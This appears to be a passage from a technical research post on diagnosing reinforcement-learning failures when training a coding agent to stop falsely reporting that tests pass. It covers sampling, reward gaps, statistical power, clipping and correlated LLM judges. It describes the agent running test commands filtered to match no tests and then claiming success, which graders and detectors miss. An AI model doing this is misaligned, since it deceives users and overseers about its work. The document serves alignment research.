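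The coding agent's developers could likewise supply whichever kind of report is missing, through supervised training on honest reports or more long tasks that lead to false ones. *InT* (2026) uses a cautious form of supervised training for difficult reasoning problems, making short interventions in the model's own attempts so that most of the text stays typical of the model. Training on the edited attempts reduced the share of problems with no correct rollouts during reinforcement learning.

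The next intervention replaces the grader with one that the developers trust, such as a program that searches the command log for a test run, while leaving the tasks and the algorithm alone. If false reports now decline, the old grader was probably at fault. But a new reward can also cure a sampling failure, as Clay and colleagues found with a competition mathematics problem. The figures are success rates in per cent, from 128 attempts:

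| Starting model | No reinforcement learning | Reward for the right answer only | Reward for partial progress too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.9 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| Trained towards the answer | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Trained away from the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original reward was correct, since it favoured right answers over wrong ones. It failed with the original model because that model rarely produced right answers. The finer reward also gave credit for steps that the model could already produce, and these led it to the answer. For a model that often reached the answer at the start of training, the finer reward made almost no difference. The developers should therefore keep the trusted reward as coarse as the old one, with one score for honest reports and another for false ones. Otherwise they couldn't tell from a success which stage they had repaired.

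Researchers should also judge the result by the behaviour, because average reward can rise without the model learning to solve the problem. With the finer reward, the model that had been trained away from the answer reached an average reward of about 0.6 but never solved the problem.

The last intervention is supervised training on honest rollouts that reinforcement learning has already used. It uses no rewards or advantages, and normally no clipping or KL penalty. If false reports on those tasks fall after supervised training but not after reinforcement learning, the samples were adequate and the model could learn from them. If the reward gap is also clear, the fault must be in how reinforcement learning used the rewards. If false reports don't fall under either method, developers should look for a fault that both share, such as new weights never reaching the program that generates the rollouts.

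This comparison is fair only when the rollouts contain plenty of both kinds of report. When nearly every report is false, supervised training changes the log-odds much faster even if the reinforcement learning code is correct. Brown and colleagues also note that demonstrations make good behaviour likely only on the training inputs, unless the effect generalises, so the developers still have to test new situations separately.

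| Change | False reports now fall on training tasks | They still don't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Supply both kinds of report | Sampling was at fault | The reward or the update is at fault as well |
| Substitute a trusted reward that is equally coarse | The old reward was at fault | Check sampling, then the update |
| Supervised training on the same honest rollouts | Suspect the reward, or the update if the gap is clear | Suspect a fault that both kinds of training share |

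If any of these changes reduces false reports on training tasks but not in customers' projects, a generalisation failure remains.

### Diagnosing the coding agent

Suppose the developers have stored 200,000 rollouts from a training run. Two per cent of them (4,000) are on long tasks, and 0.5 per cent of those (20) end in a false report. If the rollouts came in groups of 16 and false reports are equally likely on every long task, only about 19 of the 12,500 groups contain one. The correction was therefore very weak, however good the grader was.

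The developers might still want to use the 20 cases to test the grader, which accepts or rejects each rollout. If $q$ is the share of rollouts it accepts and $n$ the number of rollouts, the standard error of the reward gap is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{q_{\text{honest}}(1-q_{\text{honest}})}{n_{\text{honest}}}+\frac{q_{\text{false}}(1-q_{\text{false}})}{n_{\text{false}}}}.$$

With 3,980 honest reports, 20 false ones and an acceptance rate near one half for both, the standard error of the gap between the two acceptance rates is about 0.11. Nearly all of that error comes from having only 20 false reports, so adding honest ones would barely reduce it. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.22 either side of the measured gap.

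The usual statistical test would therefore detect a true gap of 0.1 only about 14 per cent of the time. A grader that ignored the report would still show a gap of 0.1 or more about one time in five, and the developers might then wrongly conclude that the grader works and start changing the learning rate. Twenty cases can still reveal a large gap. If the grader accepted 75 per cent of honest reports and 25 per cent of false ones, the difference would be about five standard errors.

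Statisticians often plan for 80 per cent *power*, meaning that a test should detect a real effect of the chosen size four times out of five. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes a calculation of this kind. With plenty of honest reports and the usual 5 per cent rate of false alarms, the number of false reports needed to detect a gap of 0.1 is

$$n_{\text{false}}\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.25}{0.1^2}\approx196.$$

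The developers need about 200 cases, ten times as many as they have. To detect a gap of 0.05 they would need about 800.

These figures assume that the cases are independent. If the 20 false reports came from only five tasks, and the grader treated all reports on one task alike, the standard error would be about 0.22. The formula also relies on a normal approximation, which is unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. If the grader rejected all 20 false reports, for example, the formula would give a standard error of zero for their acceptance rate, but an exact calculation shows that the true rate could be as high as 17 per cent. Verma reports an evaluation whose rankings changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500.

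Collecting 200 false reports would take two million rollouts at the current mix of tasks. If the developers ran only long tasks, they would need about 40,000, and they wouldn't have to train on them. Editing stored rollouts would take even less compute. If rewriting the closing message changed the grader's verdict in 10 per cent of pairs, always in favour of honesty, about 70 pairs would be enough, and the developers could make them from the honest reports they already have. However, the grader may treat an edited report differently from one that the agent wrote.

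Suppose the developers collect the 40,000 rollouts and get 200 false reports. On the same prompts, the grader accepts 51 per cent of honest reports and 50 per cent of false ones. The gap is 0.01, with a confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.08, which rules out even a gap of 0.1. The run therefore had a reward failure as well as a sampling failure. The developers change the grader so that it checks the command log, then rescore the stored rollouts to confirm that honest reports now get more reward than false ones. They also raise the share of long tasks in training from 2 to 50 per cent. At the original rate of false reports on long tasks, 200,000 rollouts would then contain 500 false reports instead of 20.

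After restarting training, they find that one update makes the recorded false reports less probable and the honest ones more probable, so the update works on these cases. They then measure the rate of false reports on fresh long Python tasks. Detecting a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent with 80 per cent power requires about 9,400 rollouts from the agent before training and another 9,400 afterwards. If the rate falls on these tasks but not in customers' Java projects, a generalisation failure remains. They can then vary the share of Java tasks in training to see whether more coverage would remove it.

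### The order of checks

The developers had to check sampling first because the reward test had almost nothing to measure without enough false reports. The other checks depend on earlier ones in the same way, which gives the following order:

1. *Count the cases.* Label the rollouts independently of the grader and count the long tasks, both kinds of report and the groups that contain both. If the rarer kind has too few cases for the gap that matters, collect or construct more before judging the grader.
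2. *Measure the reward gap on matched prompts.* If it is too small or negative, repair the grader. If it is positive but learning is slow, grade the same rollouts again to check for noise.
3. *Compare the model before and after an update.* If the recorded behaviours don't become more or less probable as the rewards imply, try supervised training on the same rollouts and a simple task with a known best score.
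4. *Measure the rate on fresh prompts from training situations.* If it hasn't fallen despite a working update, check whether later updates reversed the correction or whether it applies only to the recorded tasks.
5. *Measure the rate in new situations.* If it stays high while the rate in training situations falls, the correction hasn't carried over.

When false reports are common, a few hundred fresh prompts are enough to measure their rate in training situations, so the developers can take this measurement immediately after the counts. If training penalised false reports in those situations and the rate has fallen a long way, they can go straight to testing new situations.

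Brown and colleagues followed much the same order in an experiment where two models debated and a third judged them. A prompt told the debaters to choose wrong answers to medical questions, and the researchers wanted to know why training corrected this so slowly. They had chosen the training questions themselves, so they knew that medical questions were included. In the transcripts, the debaters often failed to carry out the instruction convincingly. A language model that didn't know about the instruction labelled features of many transcripts, and the judge gave lower scores when those failures appeared. The debaters also followed the instruction less often on medical questions as training went on, so the updates were having some effect. The remaining possibility was a generalisation failure, and changing the mix of questions in the training batches removed the behaviour.

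Brown and colleagues took a long time to make the diagnosis, even though they had created the behaviour and knew its trigger. Developers who discover a habit after training have to find the trigger before they can count anything.

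## When do these tests point to the wrong stage?

Checking the stages in order assumes that the first abnormal measurement shows which stage failed. That works within one update, but over a whole run the stages form a loop, because the updated model generates the next rollouts. An apparent fault in the update can therefore begin in sampling, or even before reinforcement learning starts.

### When earlier training starves the update

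When a model never produces the behaviour to reward, a common remedy is to train it on supervised examples first. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, studied what happens when a model is trained on them for too long. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with worked solutions and saved it at five points, after 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each saved copy with the same 400 steps of GRPO, using groups of eight, no KL penalty and a reward only for programs that passed every test. They ran the whole experiment with three random seeds, and the table gives the averages.

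| Passes through the supervised data | Entropy before GRPO | Solved at first attempt before GRPO (per cent) | Best share solved within ten attempts during GRPO (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1 | 80.6 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3 | 75.0 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9 | 67.1 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3 | 60.8 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7 | 48.1 |

A developer who chose the copy with the best first-attempt score would have picked the one that did worst in reinforcement learning. In one seed, that copy solved 8.5 per cent of problems at the first attempt after 50 steps and only 2.0 per cent after 200. At 2.0 per cent, about 85 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain only failures and provide no gradient. The logs would look like those of a frozen update, but the copy with one pass of supervised training learned with the same update code. Starting the same run from an earlier supervised checkpoint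 is therefore the useful control.

The 85 per cent figure was calculated from the success rate on 40 evaluation problems, rather than counted in the training groups, which came from a separate set. Uniform groups also explain why a model keeps performing badly better than they explain its initial decline, since the most heavily trained copy would have had only about 19 per cent uniform groups before GRPO. Aphale and Liu argue that near-identical rollouts started the decline and that optimiser momentum and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters) continued it, but they tested neither claim.

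One attempted repair adds to the doubt. Label smoothing, which spreads a little probability over every token during supervised training, raised the first-attempt score of the most heavily trained copy to 60.0 per cent. At that score, fewer than 2 per cent of groups should have uniform rewards, yet the best ten-attempt score during GRPO was only 21.4 per cent. Something other than uniform rewards must have started that collapse. A KL penalty didn't help either, though each repair was tested with only one seed.

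The size of the effect depends on the measure and the model. When the researchers drew 128 samples per problem after training, the copies with 1.0 and 5.8 passes solved 59.7 and 55.3 per cent of problems within ten attempts, a much smaller gap than in the table. The best copy, at 64.3 per cent, had 1.9 passes, and its entropy was below the researchers' proposed warning level of 0.18. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started at 35 to 41 per cent on first attempts, reached 86 to 89 per cent within ten attempts however long its supervised training lasted. The experiment shows that the length of supervised training can decide whether reinforcement learning works, but the mechanism is less certain.

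### Why blame does not divide into shares

When two stages fail together, it is tempting to ask how much each contributed. Take a run in which long tasks make up one input in 1,000 and the reward gap on them is 0.01. One repair raises the share of long tasks to one in ten, and the other raises the gap to 1. With a step size of 4 and false reports starting at 50 per cent, the formula gives these rates after 100 updates:

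| | Reward gap of 0.01 | Reward gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks 1 in 1,000 | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| Long tasks 1 in 10 | 47.5% | 2.9% |

Whether the developers repair sampling or reward first, the first repair lowers the rate by 2.5 points and the second lowers it by another 44.6. Averaging the two orders would give each repair half the credit, but that split is only a convention. Dividing the credit on a logarithmic scale also gives equal shares here, since each repair makes the correction 100 times faster. This method fails when a factor is zero, as when the grader ignores the report entirely.

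Testing one repair at a time is risky for the same reason. Detecting a difference between 50.0 and 47.5 per cent with 80 per cent power takes about 6,300 rollouts from each run, so developers with fewer rollouts could easily conclude that neither stage was at fault. They should leave the first repair in place while they try the second, or test all four combinations of the two repairs if they have the resources.

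*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes a real case in which fixing the reward was not enough on its own. In its programming experiments, rewarding a model for reporting its own failures increased or restored such reports as long as the model still sometimes produced them. Once they had disappeared from the samples, there was nothing for the reward to reinforce. Someone who changed only the reward at that point would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that the old reward was not at fault.

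### Inserted rollouts

Developers can add a missing behaviour to a group of rollouts by hand. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) introduced LUFFY, a version of GRPO that mixes the model's own rollouts with solutions from other sources. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) ran LUFFY as a comparison, with one outside solution for every seven of the model's own. It computed the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over all eight. If seven of the coding agent's reports are false and earn 0, and the inserted honest report earns 1, the honest report gets an advantage of +2.65 and each false one gets −0.38. Without the inserted report, every reward would be 0, so every advantage would be zero too.

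The inserted text may still have little effect on the update. GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by the same probability ratio it uses for clipping. If another model wrote the honest report and gave a key token a probability of 0.9, but the agent gives it 0.01, the ratio is 0.011, so the token has about 1 per cent of its normal effect.

Clipping can even prevent training from discouraging an inserted false report. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that a token with a negative advantage gives no gradient once its ratio is below the lower clipping limit, usually 0.8. An inserted token with a ratio of 0.011 starts below this limit. The training program could instead treat the inserted text as the agent's own, so that the ratio starts at 1, but the *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) notes that a rare token then soon reaches the upper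 limit. LUFFY reshapes the ratio to reduce such problems.

The developers would count plenty of mixed groups, see no change in the agent and suspect the reward. To avoid this, they should record the ratios and the clipped share for the inserted tokens alone. A second run can include the inserted report in the group's average but leave out its gradient. If false reports fall as fast in that run as in the first, the agent is learning from the penalties on its own reports, not from imitating the inserted one.

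A model can appear to succeed by imitating the solutions it was trained on. The LUFFY study compared the trained models' outputs with the outside solutions using BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 100. The score was 8.8 after ordinary reinforcement learning, 44.8 after LUFFY and 57.5 after supervised training. An agent could similarly learn the wording of an honest report without running any tests, so the developers have to check its reports against the command log.

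The share of tokens clipped across a whole batch is a poor guide to whether clipping is the problem. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an algorithm that clips entire responses and trained more efficiently than GRPO, despite discarding about 100 times as many tokens. A low share can also be misleading. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) replayed saved checkpoints on identical data with and without clipping. With large batches, clipping affected only about 0.5 per cent of tokens, but the gradient from those tokens had more than half the magnitude of the full gradient.

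Replaying a checkpoint isolates the effect of clipping because nothing else differs, whereas changing the clipping limit for a whole run changes other things too. When Li and colleagues widened the limit, the model learned faster at first, but the gain faded and one of two runs collapsed.

### More data, larger steps and new rewards

Adding long tasks gives the grader more false reports to penalise, but if the new tasks are also more varied, the correction may generalise more widely. A control run can use the same mix of tasks with a reward that ignores the closing message. If false reports fall in that run too, the extra penalties don't fully explain the drop.

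If the developers add long tasks without removing others, the batch also grows. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the logged gradient norm fell almost in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, as expected when most of the norm is noise. At the fitted rate, doubling the batch lowers the norm by 28 per cent, which a developer could mistake for a weakening update. Keeping the old learning rate with the larger batch also made the model learn less from each rollout, so it is simpler to hold the batch size fixed.

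A higher learning rate strengthens a weak update but also amplifies noise. If the developers double the rate and halve the number of updates, the average movement stays the same, but the random movement grows by about 41 per cent because errors have fewer steps over which to cancel. Performance may also collapse if the rate is too high. Suk and Duan derived a threshold step size for this collapse that depends on response length and success rate.

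In 21 runs without clipping, Li and colleagues found that doubling the learning rate made training collapse about 36 to 39 per cent sooner, measured in rollouts. Random errors alone should have made it collapse 75 per cent sooner, so they attribute the collapse to accumulated drift in one direction. Whatever the cause, a failed run at a high rate doesn't prove that the original rate was adequate.

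The control is to try learning rates above and below the original and plot false reports against the learning rate times the number of updates. If only the size of the steps matters, the curves coincide. If the high-rate curve lies above the others, noise or instability is interfering, and if the low-rate curve does, rounding is a likely cause.

Swapping in a trusted reward changes the spread of the scores as well as their accuracy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models and judged quality with another. One of the training reward models ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them similar scores, and it improved quality much more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of Pythia's own outputs correctly. In a short diagnostic run, a more accurate reward model could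 therefore look worse than the one it replaced. Over a longer run, the less accurate rewards can do harm, as the model learns to exploit their errors.

The researchers had put the reward models on a common scale, but the variance of the rewards for a typical prompt still ranged from 0.11 to 0.63. The coding agent's developers would therefore have to match the spread of the graders' rewards within groups of long-task rollouts. They can also shuffle the new grader's scores among the rollouts in each group. This preserves the spread but removes the information about which rollout earned which score, so if false reports fall just as fast with shuffled scores, the new grader's accuracy was not the reason they fell.

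### When the detector shares the grader's blind spot

All of these tests depend on identifying which reports are false. So far they have relied on the command log for this, but a log can be misleading. Suppose the agent sometimes runs a test command with a filter that matches no tests, then reports that all tests pass. The grader accepts the report because the log contains a test command, and the detector that labels rollouts for the developers uses the same rule.

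Of 10,000 rollouts on long tasks, 1,000 end in a false report. Of these, 100 contain no test command, and the other 900 contain one that ran no tests. The grader accepts every honest report.

| | According to the detector | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of false reports the grader accepts | 0% | 90% |
| Reward gap | 1 | 0.1 |
| Groups of 16 with a false report, if all tasks are alike | 15% | 81% |

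False reports are common, and the grader misses most of them. The detector misses the same ones, so its figures make the behaviour look rare and the grader look perfect, which suggests a sampling failure. If the developers respond by adding long tasks, training will remove the 100 cases that both programs detect, and the detector will then find no false reports on the training tasks. Customers who rerun the tests will still find false reports, and the developers may conclude that the correction failed to generalise.

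The detector's error is hard to notice because the false reports it misses remain after training has removed the ones it catches. The developers can look for these by rerunning the tests for a random sample of the reports it labels honest. Since 900 of those 9,900 reports are false, 32 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one in 1,000 were false, the same chance would require about 3,000 checks. They can also plant known false reports of several kinds and see which ones the detector catches.

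### Do different judges make different mistakes?

Where no program can verify the behaviour, developers often use one language model as the grader and another as the detector. Using two models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

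For two judges with the same error rate $e$ and an error correlation $\rho$, the chance that the second errs where the first has erred is

$$e+\rho(1-e).$$

With an error rate of 8 per cent and a correlation of 0.56, that chance is about 60 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for independent judges. A detector like this would miss about three-fifths of the false reports that the grader had wrongly accepted. The correlation comes from comparing responses, so it may differ for reading command logs.

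Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Errors by leading models from different developers had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. But the small models were right only 66 per cent of the time, so one of them would still repeat about 45 per cent of the leading model's errors and get many other cases wrong.

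Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine carried about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9 per cent of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent voters. The reference answers were majority votes of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings.

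In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. A different type of judge may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models, but could not determine the cause.

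Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure how accurate the judges are and what mistakes they share. Developers diagnosing a training run need to include reports that the grader and the detector both accept, because a sample of only their disagreements would never reveal a mistake that both make.

### When the evaluation runs the model differently

Even correct labels can point to the wrong stage if the evaluation generates text differently from training. Aphale and Liu point out that developers often test a model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, although GRPO samples tokens at random during training.

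Suppose a single token decides whether the coding agent's report is false. If training lowers the probability of a false report from 99 to 60 per cent, every report in a greedy evaluation will still be false, and the developers may suspect that the update failed or that its effect did not transfer. If the probability then falls to 40 per cent, the greedy evaluation will contain no false reports, although random sampling would still produce them 40 per cent of the time.

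Verma advises checking the sample size, the decoding settings and the code that extracts answers whenever an evaluation result fails to reproduce. The prompt format needs checking too, including any system prompt used only in training or only in the evaluation. The developers can test for all these differences except sample size by running the training prompts through the evaluation program and the evaluation prompts through the training program, using the same saved copy of the agent. If the rate of false reports depends on the program and not on the prompts, the apparent failure to generalise comes from how the evaluation runs the agent.
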